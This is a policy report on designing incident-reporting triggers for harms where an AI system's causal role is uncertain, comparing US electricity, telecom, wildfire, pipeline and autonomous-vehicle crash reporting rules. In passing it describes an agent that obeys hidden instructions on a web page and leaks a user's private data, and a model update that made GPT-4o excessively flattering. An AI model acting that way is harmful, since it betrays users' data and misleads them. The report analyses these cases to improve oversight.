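# Designing Reporting Triggers for Incidents Where AI Causation Is Ambiguous

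## What a reporting trigger does and why AI causes are hard to establish

A reporting trigger is the set of conditions that obliges someone to tell an authority about an event. Industries in which failures can injure people or interrupt essential services have long had such rules. In the United States, banks have 36 hours to notify their federal regulator of a cyber incident, and civilian federal agencies have one hour to alert the national cybersecurity agency, as Dixon and Frase note in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024). Lawmakers are now writing similar rules for artificial intelligence. These are difficult to apply because the duty to report depends on a link between the event and an AI system, and nobody may know whether that link exists when the report is due.

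A reporting trigger has four parts. The reporter is the person or organisation that must report. The severity threshold is the amount of harm or disruption above which an event becomes reportable, such as a number of customers without power. The attribution rule states when an event counts as connected to an AI system. The deadline is how soon the report is due, which can vary with the harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes a range from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the most benign. The parts constrain each other. For example, a one-hour deadline is incompatible with an attribution rule that takes a laboratory a month to apply.

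For the duty to bind anyone, the law must also name the body that receives the report and set a consequence for not reporting. Few laws do all of this, so a drafter has little finished text to copy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey that leaves out the United States and China, found 27 provisions that impose or recommend a duty to report serious AI incidents. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no such duty of their own. Most of the provisions name a recipient but leave open which harm triggers the duty, how long the reporter has, or both. Only three state both a deadline and a consequence. The survey covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many tasks, so rules for narrower tools such as a demand forecast may exist elsewhere.

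### Three hypothetical cases

In the outage case, a grid operator relies on an AI forecast of the day's electricity demand. The forecast is too low, so the operator keeps too little spare capacity ready. That same day a generator trips, meaning its protective equipment disconnects it without warning, and part of the network loses power. With a better forecast, the operator would have kept more spare capacity, and perhaps fewer customers would have lost power. If the generator had kept running, the bad forecast might only have cost some money. This is partial causation, because the AI system contributed to the harm together with other causes and its share is uncertain.

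In the ignition case, a utility uses an AI model to rank the trees along its power lines by how urgently they need trimming. One tree gets a low rank and the crew postpones trimming it. Many months later, the tree touches the line and starts a fire. The delay makes the ranking's role harder to establish because other factors have intervened, including a season of growth, a dry spell, and perhaps an inspection that could have caught the problem. The utility may also be running a newer version of the model and have no copy of the old ranking.

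In the injury case, a car's driver-assistance system hands control back to the driver seconds before a crash. The driver says the warning came too late, and the manufacturer says the driver was not watching the road. Causation is contested when parties with a stake in the answer give incompatible accounts of it, often based on different evidence. Here, the manufacturer has the vehicle's data and the driver relies on memory.

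The labels overlap. The fire also had several causes, and its origin will become contested once someone sues. Delay can be worse than in the ignition case because some harms have no clear beginning. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components entered the decision process or when the harm to the families ended.

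### Reporting before anyone knows the cause

Reporting tells an authority that something happened, investigation establishes why, and liability determines who must pay or take the blame. American transport regulation separates reporting from investigation. Operators report significant accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, whose investigators then look for root causes with the help of data recorders. European aviation law also separates reporting from liability. Under the European Union's Regulation 376/2014, the sole objective of reporting aviation occurrences is to prevent accidents. The regulation expressly excludes attributing blame or liability, and it protects the people who report.

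That separation matters most when the cause is in dispute. If filing a report in the injury case meant conceding that the driver-assistance system caused the crash, the manufacturer would have good reason to wait for its lawyers before filing. It concedes much less by reporting only that the system was active, someone was hurt and the cause is unknown.

Reporting deadlines run in hours or days, but a serious investigation can take months. Dixon and Frase describe how US rules for federal agencies moved root-cause analysis to the end of the incident-handling process so that response teams hear sooner. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the European Commission's templates for AI incidents similarly call for a likely cause at first and the definitive one in the final report.

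A rule that required an established cause before anyone had to report would also be circular, because the investigations that establish causes often start with a report. The authority would hear mainly about cases that somebody had already solved, and the reporter would decide which those were. It would hear least about unfamiliar failures, which are much of the reason for collecting reports. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that many risks of advanced AI depend on context and may become apparent only after deployment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says one benefit of adverse event reporting is that regulators do not have to specify in advance which harms they are looking for.

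Ordinary phrasing can reintroduce the circularity. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) describe such systems as collecting information about events "caused by general-purpose AI". That wording is harmless as a description of a field, but in a statute it would require reporters to know whether AI caused an event before reporting it.

Dropping causation from the trigger altogether could produce too many reports. A utility that uses AI anywhere in its business might have to report every blackout. Sidhu and colleagues note that a wider scope may burden both reporters and authorities, especially if someone has to review each report by hand. So most proposals keep some causal filter. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response.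 The first criterion an incident must meet is that AI was a causal factor, though assessors can attach a level of confidence to their answer. When they tested the criteria on ten incidents, the result for an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, in which AI involvement was unconfirmed, was "discard". That may be sensible for international escalation, but if a national authority wants to find out whether AI was involved, discarding the case would prevent it from investigating.

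### Why AI is harder to trace than a broken part

AI systems leave less evidence of how they failed than mechanical parts do. When a bolt shears, the fracture surface shows a good deal about how the metal failed, and another bolt from the same batch will behave in much the same way under test.

AI causes are hard to establish partly because AI systems' outputs vary. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a sound answer once and a bad one the next time. A forecasting model may always give the same output for the same input, but reproducing its forecast still requires that morning's weather data, which someone must have saved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) covers systems that carry out tasks on their own with software tools. It gives the example of a customer-service agent that normally looks up a customer's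 orders but falls back on generic advice when a limit on data requests blocks the lookup. An investigator who tests the agent when there are too few requests to reach the limit will not see the problem.

Ezell and colleagues also show how one failure can have several true explanations. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing hidden malicious instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The leak happened both because the developer screened the agent's inputs poorly and because the malicious page was available for the agent to read. Each explanation suggests a different repair and, in a dispute, a different party to blame.

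Causation is also harder to establish when people act on an AI system's advice. Someone at the grid operator looked at the forecast and scheduled the reserve, and someone at the utility approved the trimming plan. Asking whether the AI system caused the harm means asking whether the harm would have happened without the system's behaviour. Paeth and colleagues point out that this question is counterfactual and that its answer can be "unattainable". When a person acted on the advice, the answer depends on what that person would have decided on other advice, which no log records. Gomez and colleagues encountered a related problem with psychological harm from chatbots. The harm builds up over many conversations, so the question can't be answered for any single one.

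Software can also change in ways its users cannot see. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Even with access to everything an investigator could want, the company could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. The following month, a change to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to raise a political topic in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues discuss both episodes, which concern chatbots. A tree-ranking model probably has a simpler history, but its vendor may update it too, and in the ignition case there could be several releases between the ranking and the fire.

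The vendor holds most of the records that might settle such questions. According to Ezell and colleagues, an investigator needs logs of the system's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. Public incident databases usually lack this material because they depend on voluntary reports and much of the material is sensitive. Gomez and colleagues call the resulting split "detection asymmetry". Developers can see the hazard but have the least institutional incentive to report it, while those who could assess the harm cannot see what caused it. In the outage case, the utility knows that a town lost power, but the vendor may know only that its model was off that day.

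Requiring vendors to hand over their records would help only partly, because their own monitoring misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Paeth and colleagues warn that logs may never have captured the relevant facts, or may have been destroyed or corrupted. They expect some information to be missing even under mandatory reporting, but add that similar uncertainty has not stopped incident reporting in aviation or cybersecurity.

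### The OECD definition

Much of the work on AI incidents starts from a definition by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set it out. An incident can be a single event, a circumstance or a series of events, and the required link is that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. Four kinds of harm count:

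- injury to people or damage to their health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The three cases all involve harm on this list, but it is less clear whether they involve the right link. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists possible links, and a submitter selects all that apply. The last column below shows which links might apply to each hypothetical case.

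| Link | Class | OECD example | Possible fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | Direct | A self-driving car misreads road signals and collides | Injury case, on the driver's account |
| Contributing factor | Direct | A traffic system adds to congestion during an emergency response | Outage case |
| Failure to act | Direct | A fraud detector misses suspicious transactions | Ignition case, if the model should have flagged the tree |
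| Over-reliance or intentional misuse | Indirect | A physician accepts a wrong treatment suggestion | Outage case, if nobody checked the forecast |
| Human error | Indirect | A driver stops a car from changing lanes after it has detected a collision | Injury case, on the manufacturer's account |
| Failure to comply with the law | Indirect | A system violates users' privacy rights | None |

The category handles the injury case surprisingly well. The driver and the manufacturer can attribute the crash to different links in the causal chain, but it is an AI incident on either account, so nobody has to resolve the dispute before reporting it. However, the category excludes very little. It even includes the lane-changing example, where the human was wrong, not the machine.

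The definition also supplies no causal test. It sets no minimum contribution, no standard of proof, and no limit on how long before the harm the AI system may have contributed. Perset and Aranda clarify that small incidents can add up to a serious one and that the resulting harm can be prolonged, but they do not say how long before a fire a tree ranking can be made and still count as having "led to" it. Because "leads to" is still a causal phrase, an operator who honestly believes that the blackout would have happened anyway can conclude that the forecast did not lead to it and file no report, while a neighbouring operator with the same facts files one.

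Other definitions set different thresholds. Dixon and Frase describe an AI incident as harm that "can be directly linked" to an AI system's behaviour, which would probably exclude the ignition case. The AI Incident Database requires only that a system be "implicated", which would include all three cases. The OECD deliberately kept its definition loose because it wanted a common vocabulary and left each jurisdiction to decide which incidents to address. But the EU's AI Act uses the same "directly or indirectly" wording in its binding definition of a serious incident, under which a company has to decide within days whether it must report.

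## What outage, fire and pipeline records count and what they miss

US regulators of electricity, telecoms and pipelines were collecting incident reports long before anyone proposed an AI reporting trigger. Most of their rules avoid the difficulty in the OECD's "leads to" wording because they require operators to report an outage or spill based on its size, not its cause. A utility that loses enough load must report it whether the cause was a storm, a broken transformer or a bad forecast. The records should therefore already include some events to which an AI system contributed. Identifying those events depends on which ones cross the severity threshold and what the operator must record about the cause.

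Four regimes cover ground close to the outage and ignition cases. The injury case belongs with crash reports, which work differently.

| Regime | Main severity thresholds | First report due | How the operator records the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity disturbances (Form DOE-417, formerly OE-417) | Uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts for 15 minutes, or 50,000 customers without power for an hour | 1 hour for the first, 6 hours for the second | As many tick boxes as apply, plus a narrative |
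| Telecom outages (FCC) | 30 minutes and 900,000 user-minutes | 2 hours after discovery for most providers | One direct cause, one root cause, up to two contributing factors, plus a narrative |
| Power-line fires in California | Spread of more than one metre | Annual report | A suspected initiating event |
| Pipeline accidents (PHMSA) | Five gallons of oil, three million cubic feet of gas, a death or a hospital admission | 1 hour by telephone if serious, 30 days in writing | One apparent cause, a control-room question, plus a narrative |

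### Electricity disturbances

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Form DOE-417 Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report* lists 27 criteria, any one of which requires a report. Nine require it within an hour, four within six hours, and most of the rest by the end of the next business day or within 24 hours, whichever is later. A final version is due 72 hours after the incident. The department's *DOE417 Form Instructions* requires utilities, the organisations that balance and coordinate the grid, and some large generators to file, but not companies that only sell forecasting software.

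When the same forecast error precedes an outage, whether the outage must be reported can depend on whether the power failed or staff cut it off deliberately. Suppose the outage case cuts off 40,000 customers and 180 megawatts for 50 minutes, on a system with a peak demand of 5,000 megawatts. If the power failed, the event is below every size limit for lost load, and the operator need not report it unless another criterion applies. If staff disconnected the same customers under an emergency policy to protect the rest of the grid, the loss is above the 100-megawatt limit for deliberate disconnection, and the operator must report it within an hour.

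If the loss was large enough to report, the operator ticks every cause that applies. The choices include physical attack, cyber event, fuel shortage, generator failure, transmission failure, weather, "operator action(s)", other and unknown, but not software or AI. "Cyber event" does not apply, although it looks closest, because the instructions define it as a disruption caused by unauthorised access, and the grid operator was authorised to run its own forecasting model. The obvious box to tick is generator failure. "Inadequate electric resources to serve load" describes the outage well, but it is on the list of impacts, so ticking it records that supply fell short and not why. An operator might also tick "operator action(s)", since a person scheduled the reserve, but that would not record that the person relied on the forecast.

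The only place left to record the forecast is the form's free text. The form has a short comment field for the cause, which the department can publish, and a longer narrative, parts of which it can withhold under Freedom of Information Act exemptions. Someone searching the public data would find the forecast only if the operator had chosen to mention it in the comment field.

A U.S. Department of Energy regulation on initial reports is better suited to uncertain causes. The utility describes the events that initiated the disturbance "to the extent known or reasonably suspected", so the utility can mention a suspicion without proving it. In the outage case, though, the initiating event was the generator trip. The thin reserve was a condition that made the trip worse, and an operator could comply with the regulation without mentioning it.

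The form covers some software failures. A control centre that loses all its monitoring or control capability for 30 minutes must report even if no customer loses power. An AI tool crash that disabled the control room's screens for that long would meet this criterion, but wrong numbers from a tool that kept running would not.

### Telecom outages

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) measures outages in user-minutes, the length of the outage in minutes multiplied by the number of users it may have affected. The general threshold for reporting is 900,000 user-minutes, which is equivalent to a 30-minute outage that may have affected 30,000 users. The FCC's *Disruptions to Communications* (2004), amended as recently as January 2026, requires telephone, cable and wireless companies to send a notification within 120 minutes of discovering an outage of that size, a fuller report within 72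 hours and a final report within 30 days. Companies that carry calls over the internet have 24 hours to send the first notice of most outages. Deadlines are shorter when an outage affects emergency calls.

One FCC provision sets a default for missing evidence. Companies must report an outage at certain call-routing facilities if it blocks at least a set number of calls. A company that can't count the blocked calls can estimate them from past traffic, and if it can't do that either, "for whatever reason", it must report the outage. The FCC applies this default to an outage's size and not its cause, but a legislator could extend it to cause by requiring a report when nobody can confirm or rule out a link to AI.

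The cause fields are more detailed than those on the electricity form. The FCC's *Network Outage Reporting System Information Sharing User Manual* (2022) separates the direct cause, which is the event that triggered the outage, from the root cause, which is the underlying problem whose repair would prevent a repeat. If a digger cuts a cable and the network has no second route, the cut is the direct cause and the missing route may be the root cause. The operator can add two contributing factors, which are closely linked problems whose correction beforehand might have prevented or reduced the outage. The forecast in the outage case fits that definition well.

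The codes themselves fit it less well. If a telephone company relied on an AI forecast of call traffic, much as the grid operator relies on its demand forecast, and its switches then overloaded, the company could reasonably choose a code for poor network-management controls, one for faulty software design, or, if a technician accepted the forecast without checking it, one for employee error. None of these codes identifies an AI system. The field for failed equipment is more promising because it includes the vendor's name and the software release. But the company may not consider a system that ran normally and produced a wrong forecast to be failed equipment.

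The form also has separate questions on whether a lack of backup routes contributed to the outage and whether the operator suspects malicious activity. The operator answers both regardless of which cause codes it chose. A similar question about AI would be a small addition and would work even when AI was only a minor factor in the outage.

Outsiders could not use the answers in outage reports directly, because the FCC presumes the reports to be confidential. Other agencies that have access may publish only anonymised totals covering at least four companies. Equipment makers that do not run or maintain networks have no duty to report.

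### Fires from power lines in California

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) adopted a fire-reporting rule in February 2014 as part of Decision 14-02-015. The version proposed that January (CPUC, 2014) excludes sparks that burn out on the pole. It counts a fire only if the fire sustains itself in something other than electrical or communication equipment, it travels more than one metre from where it started, and the utility knows that it occurred.

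The proposed text requires only a loose link between the fire and the utility, covering events in which utility facilities are "associated with" these conditions. *Electric Grid Safety* (2014), a California State Senate background paper for a legislative hearing, paraphrases the adopted requirement more narrowly, as covering fires "caused by utility equipment". If a tree falls on a line in a storm and the grass catches fire, the utility could argue that the storm caused the fire, but it could hardly deny that its line was associated with it. The looser wording works much like an involvement test, an attribution rule that depends only on whether something was in use at or near the time of the harm.

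The fire in the ignition case would therefore enter the record without any argument about causes, provided the utility knew of it. The annual spreadsheets that utilities file give each fire's time, place and equipment, along with a suspected initiating event such as contact with vegetation. For this fire, the utility would correctly enter vegetation contact, but the spreadsheet would not include the model's low ranking of the tree or the postponed trimming. If the utility had kept its old rankings, an investigator could use the recorded times and places to look up the tree near each vegetation fire and check whether low-ranked trees started more fires than they should have.

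### Pipeline accidents

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), part of the federal Department of Transportation, has separate reporting rules for liquid and gas pipelines. In 2024, oil pipeline operators had to report spills of five gallons or more, except small spills during maintenance. A fire, explosion, death, hospital admission or costly property damage also required a report. Gas pipeline operators had to report a release if it reached three million cubic feet, badly hurt someone, or caused damage above a dollar limit that PHMSA adjusts for inflation. The five-gallon threshold is very low compared with those in the other regimes, so the records include many spills that harmed nobody.

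On the accident form for liquid pipelines, the operator picks one apparent cause from eight groups, including corrosion, excavation damage, equipment failure and incorrect operation. An accident in which an AI system misread pressure data could be filed under either of the last two. The form also has a question, absent from the other three regimes, about whether the operator investigated the control room or its staff as a cause of the accident or a contributing factor. The possible findings include staff error, fatigue, wrong procedures and incorrect operation of control-room equipment.

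Of everything in the four regimes, this question comes closest to exposing an AI contribution, because it is about contribution and the operator must answer it even when the apparent cause is corrosion. A leak-detection model that missed a leak could appear there as incorrect operation of control-room equipment, with the details in the narrative. But the operator, which has the most to lose, decides whether to investigate, since it can answer that no investigation was necessary and explain why. The question also covers only the control room, so it would miss an AI model that had scheduled the pipe's inspection too late, which is the pipeline version of the ignition case.

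### Events below the size and duration limits

The FCC's general outage count leaves out failures that end within half an hour, however many people they affect. A company need not report a 29-minute failure that affects a million users, even though it comes to 29 million user-minutes, more than thirty times the threshold. The 30-minute limit also reduces the reported size of some longer outages. In an example from the FCC manual, a failure takes out 192 high-capacity circuits and the company restores 128 of them within 30 minutes, so it reports only 64. Under the *NORS manual*, an older FCC guide to the same system, companies withdraw a report if the outage proves too short. Withdrawn reports stay in the database with a label, so the FCC, at least, could study them.

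Size limits have a similar effect on the electricity records. *Feedback on the Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report, OE-417* (Chinthavali and Tansakul, 2024), an Oak Ridge National Laboratory review for the Department of Energy, concludes that nationwide limits such as 50,000 customers or 300 megawatts probably leave out many smaller but important events. It recommends adding outages that affect fewer people but last two days or more.

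An incident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shows how a minimum outage length for reporting can miss a software problem. In January 2003 the Slammer worm overloaded the plant's network after getting in through a contractor's connection that bypassed the firewall. Staff lost the display that summarises the reactor's safety readings for nearly five hours and another monitoring computer for about six. The reactor was already offline and nobody was hurt. Plants commonly treated the loss of such a display as reportable only after eight hours, so this outage appears to have fallen short of the limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned other plants about the worm in an information notice that August.

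A record that keeps only long outages probably over-represents the AI failures that nobody caught in time. When a person notices a bad output and reverses it quickly, the outage is short, so the record leaves it out. These missing cases would best show how the system fails and what stops it.

### Events the operator does not notice

Each of these reporting duties depends on what the operator knows. The FCC's reporting deadline runs from when a company discovers the outage, and California's utilities have to report only the fires they know about. That is fair, since operators can't report what they haven't noticed, but it makes the count depend on how well each operator monitors its own equipment.

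Operators can miss large failures. In July 2010 an Enbridge oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan. Control-room staff misread the alarms and restarted the pipeline twice. They did not recognise the rupture until a worker from a local gas utility telephoned more than 17 hours later. A fallen power line that stays live is also hard to detect from a substation. The California State Senate paper describes a man in San Mateo who died in 2012 after touching a fallen line that stayed live for 32 minutes. It also mentions a dog that got a shock from a metal grate in Oakland. Such an incident may be reported in a newspaper but not to any public agency.

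Measuring how much an operator-filed record misses requires comparing it with a record the operators did not write, such as the incident reports that most of California's 900 or so fire departments send to the State Fire Marshal. For 2012, these reports show 6,748 responses to downed lines and 368 fires with a downed line as the probable cause. That year, the CPUC required utilities to report a fire only if it killed or hospitalised someone, did enough damage or drew significant media attention. The figure of 368 gives an idea of how many fires a threshold based on serious harm can miss, but it is not a count of missing reports, because the fire departments also serve areas with publicly owned utilities that do not report to the CPUC.

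Chinthavali and Tansakul report that cyber incidents are believed to be under-reported on the electricity form, but they give no rate. Without one, a regulator setting a threshold would have little basis for statistical corrections.

To recognize an AI contribution to an incident, the operator must notice the harm and then consider the AI system as a possible cause. A utility will certainly notice a fire that burns down a hillside, but it may never think to check how a model ranked one tree the year before.

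### Causes that the operator chooses, early and only once

In all four regimes the operator names the cause of its own accident. This makes sense because the operator knows the equipment and a regulator can't visit every site, but some causes are more damaging to report than others. The California State Senate paper says that a court convicted Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the state's largest utility, on 739 misdemeanour counts of criminal negligence over a fire in the town of Rough and Ready, at a time when failed tree-trimming programmes had allegedly caused numerous wildfires. A utility with that history has a reason to write "vegetation contact" and give no further detail. The FCC's final report counters this somewhat, because the person who files it swears that it is accurate to the best of their knowledge. The oath discourages lying, but it may also discourage a careful employee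 from mentioning a suspicion about an AI tool if they can't support it.

Cause codes also distort the records. According to the FCC manual, an incident should have only one root cause, even though modern technology can link two or more problems closely. When an incident has several procedural causes, companies are supposed to use the code "Insufficient Supervision/Control or Employee Error", which also covers a mistake by one employee. If a poorly trained technician followed an outdated procedure and accepted a bad recommendation from an AI tool, the database would show the same code as if the technician had pressed the wrong button. An analyst counting employee errors would count both, and might well recommend more training when the tool was at fault.

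Deadlines make this worse because causes often become clear only later. Chinthavali and Tansakul found electricity reports with blank fields for lost demand and affected customers, and they cite earlier work that found outages recorded with negative durations. They attribute such errors to the short deadlines. Operators must send a final version within 72 hours but have no duty to correct it afterwards, even if a detailed investigation finds something different. Chinthavali and Tansakul propose a second, archival report due within weeks.

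The 72-hour limit would be especially damaging for AI causes, because it can take a long time to reconstruct what a model did and why. The FCC's 30 days are better but still short for the ignition case. More usefully, the FCC's rules for undersea cables say that an operator should amend its final report if the cause was unknown at filing and later becomes known. Early filing does little harm under a rule like that, because the first report is provisional.

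### Rules that change and break the series

California's fire records have a gap of nearly eight years. The CPUC began requiring reports of vegetation fires in 1998. In 2006, PG&E and the state's two other big private electric utilities asked it to stop. They argued that small vegetation fires made up half of all reportable incidents, and that any serious fire would be reportable anyway because of the injuries or damage. The reports also burdened the CPUC's safety staff, whose policy was to investigate every incident. The CPUC dropped the requirement. The next year, power lines started five of the wildfires that devastated Southern California, and those five burned more than 334 square miles. When the requirement returned in 2014, it had a different definition, the one-metre rule, and a different schedule.

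The utilities were partly right, since a fire that destroys homes will always meet some other reporting criterion. But the small fires provided a count of near misses, events that could have caused reportable harm but did not. A small grass fire on a damp day can start the same way as a disastrous fire on a dry, windy one. Nobody can say whether the missing reports would have prevented anything in 2007, but without them it is difficult to tell whether ignitions were becoming more common in the years when utilities, regulators and the public most wanted to know. The burden on staff came partly from the CPUC's policy of investigating every reported incident. According to the Senate paper, the other large states it surveyed investigate only the most serious incidents or those in which they suspect a violation. That approach would have allowed the CPUC to keep the reports and spend less on them.

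The FCC has also changed its threshold for reporting telecom outages. It used to require a report when an outage reached 1,350 DS3-minutes, a measure of lost capacity on a type of circuit that once carried most major traffic. After networks moved to larger fibre lines, FCC (2016) called the measure obsolete, citing ten years of data that showed a marked increase in reports of minor disruptions. The current limit is 667 OC3-minutes, based on a larger circuit with the capacity of three DS3s. That equals about 2,000 DS3-minutes, roughly 50% above the old limit, so an outage of 1,500 DS3-minutes no longer has to be reported. Someone comparing the number of reports before and after the change could mistake the resulting drop for an improvement in reliability.

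Cause categories also change. ATIS, an industry body, describes how new codes for planned maintenance entered the FCC's system after a study of outages with procedural causes. If companies now use these codes for outages they would once have filed under procedural error, procedural errors will seem to decline. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, notes that a recent update to the electricity form added subcategories for some causes and a new criterion for losing 500 megawatts from inverter-based sources, such as solar farms and batteries. This became criterion 27, but the form's summary of deadlines still stops at 26. Chinthavali and Tansakul also mention that a rising count of events may only mean that operators have become better at reporting.

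Adding an AI question to any of these forms would create another break in the data. The number of AI-related outages would almost certainly climb from zero in the first years, mostly because nobody had asked about AI before. A regulator could reduce the confusion by keeping the old cause codes unchanged and adding the AI question separately, so that at least the older series continued.

### Counts without a measure of exposure

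A count of accidents means little without a measure of exposure, the amount of activity in which an accident could have happened. The California State Senate paper gives deaths among workers and the public at the three large utilities, and dividing those deaths by customer accounts changes how the utilities rank.

| Utility | Average deaths per year, 2003–2013 | Customer accounts (millions) | Deaths per year per million accounts |
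|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Gas and Electric | 5.36 | 5.36 | 1.00 |
| Southern California Edison | 5.55 | 4.90 | 1.13 |
| San Diego Gas & Electric | 1.82 | 1.38 | 1.32 |

San Diego Gas & Electric had by far the fewest deaths, 20 in the eleven years, but the highest rate per customer account. Even that high rate may be due to chance, since at PG&E's rate it would have had about 15 deaths. Customer accounts are also a rough measure, because a utility with long rural lines has more equipment per customer than one serving a city. The paper notes that differences in size, geography and the age of equipment make such comparisons difficult.

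For AI, the relevant exposure is how much operators use it. Suppose 30 of 40 reported power shortfalls happened at operators that used AI forecasts. That number is alarming if a third of comparable operators use such forecasts, but if three quarters do, it would be expected even if the forecasts had no effect. Operators file the electricity and telecom forms only when something has gone wrong, so the forms don't show how many operators use AI. Pipeline operators also file annual mileage reports, which let PHMSA calculate accidents per mile. A regulator could collect AI use in the same way, by having each grid operator report once a year which forecasting tools it relied on and for how many days, including days without incidents.

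## What crash reports and AI incident databases add

Unlike the electricity, telecom, fire and pipeline forms, US crash reports record whether an AI system was in use. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles whose automation was on at the time or shortly before. Its Standing General Order is the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The order fits the injury case closely and has been in force long enough to show its weaknesses. Public databases of AI incidents cover far more kinds of AI, but they rely on news stories and volunteers and cannot require anyone to report.

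### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers Level 2 driver assistance and automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5). Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed at the same time, but the driver must stay attentive. An automated driving system does all the driving, sometimes only on certain roads or in certain conditions. Suppose the system in the injury case is Level 2.

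Only companies that NHTSA names in a list and serves with the order have to report. According to NHTSA's May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, the list has 106 names. They include carmakers, parts suppliers, software developers and operators of driverless fleets. Drivers, independent dealers and government bodies do not have to report. A list leaves little room for argument about who must report, but NHTSA has to keep adding companies as they enter the market.

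A reportable event must include a crash on a public road in the United States. The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. A vehicle can count as involved without touching anything if its steering, braking or acceleration contributed, or allegedly contributed, to another vehicle's impact. This is the only part of the trigger that concerns the vehicle's contribution to the crash.

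The next condition is an involvement test: the system must have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash. Even a failed attempt to switch the system on counts. NHTSA chose 30 seconds to allow for the handover between car and driver and for mode confusion, in which a driver misunderstands who is in control. In the injury case, the system handed back control seconds before the crash, so the condition is met under both the driver's account and the manufacturer's. If the system had handed back control 45 seconds before the crash, the manufacturer would have had nothing to report, even if the driver never noticed the handover.

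The crash must also have one of the outcomes below. The death, injury, air bag deployment or tow-away can involve any vehicle or person in the crash, not just the automated car and its occupants.

| Outcome | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
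| An air bag deploys | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | No report | 5 days |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Only property damage, probably $1,000 or less | No report | 15th of the next month, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

The deadlines run from the day the company has "notice", which the order defines broadly. Notice can come from the vehicle itself, a customer, a news story or a lawsuit, even if the company hasn't verified the information. In the injury case, a driver's complaint that the system had been on and that someone went to hospital would start the five-day deadline, even if the manufacturer disputed everything else in the complaint.

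A company that lacks some of the information must say so and file what it has. If it later receives materially different information about certain matters, such as whether the system was engaged or how badly someone was hurt, it must update the report by the 15th of the following month. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

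### The 2025 amendment and the order's current status

NHTSA has amended the order three times, and the latest amendment took effect on June 16, 2025. Before then, companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user, and had to send an update within ten days. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. Such a short deadline is useful only when the agency acts on reports as quickly. Companies also tended to contact NHTSA directly about the most noteworthy crashes, and some had argued that the short deadline made inaccurate reports more likely.

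The amendment also ended most duplicate reports, in which a carmaker and a software supplier both described the same crash. NHTSA had found that these added little and sometimes caused confusion. Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report. That saves work, but a missing report can now mean either that nothing happened or that the company failed to file.

The most instructive change is that companies can now leave out many crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated one and did little damage. They used to report every crash involving an engaged automated driving system, however small. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency removed types of crash that seldom led to follow-up or in which the automation was unlikely to have contributed meaningfully. NHTSA made this judgement about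 causation once, for a whole class of crashes, after reviewing years of reports, so no company has to make it about its own crash. The judgement will sometimes be wrong, since NHTSA accepts that automation can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stationary. The agency still requires reports of the more severe crashes of this type.

The order runs for three years from April 2025. The Office of Management and Budget must separately approve federal collections of information, and it last approved this one in March 2023, for three years. NHTSA asked for three more years in the May 2026 notice. Most of the fourteen comments on an earlier notice were supportive, and NHTSA decided to keep the order in its current form. The proposals it turned down included reports of near misses and of total miles driven. NHTSA is also developing a rule that would add the reporting requirements to its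 regulations.

Between June 2025, when the amendment took effect, and the end of that year, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems. NHTSA says its contact with reporting companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. The recalls are good evidence that a reporting trigger can lead an authority to real defects without requiring a finding of causation.

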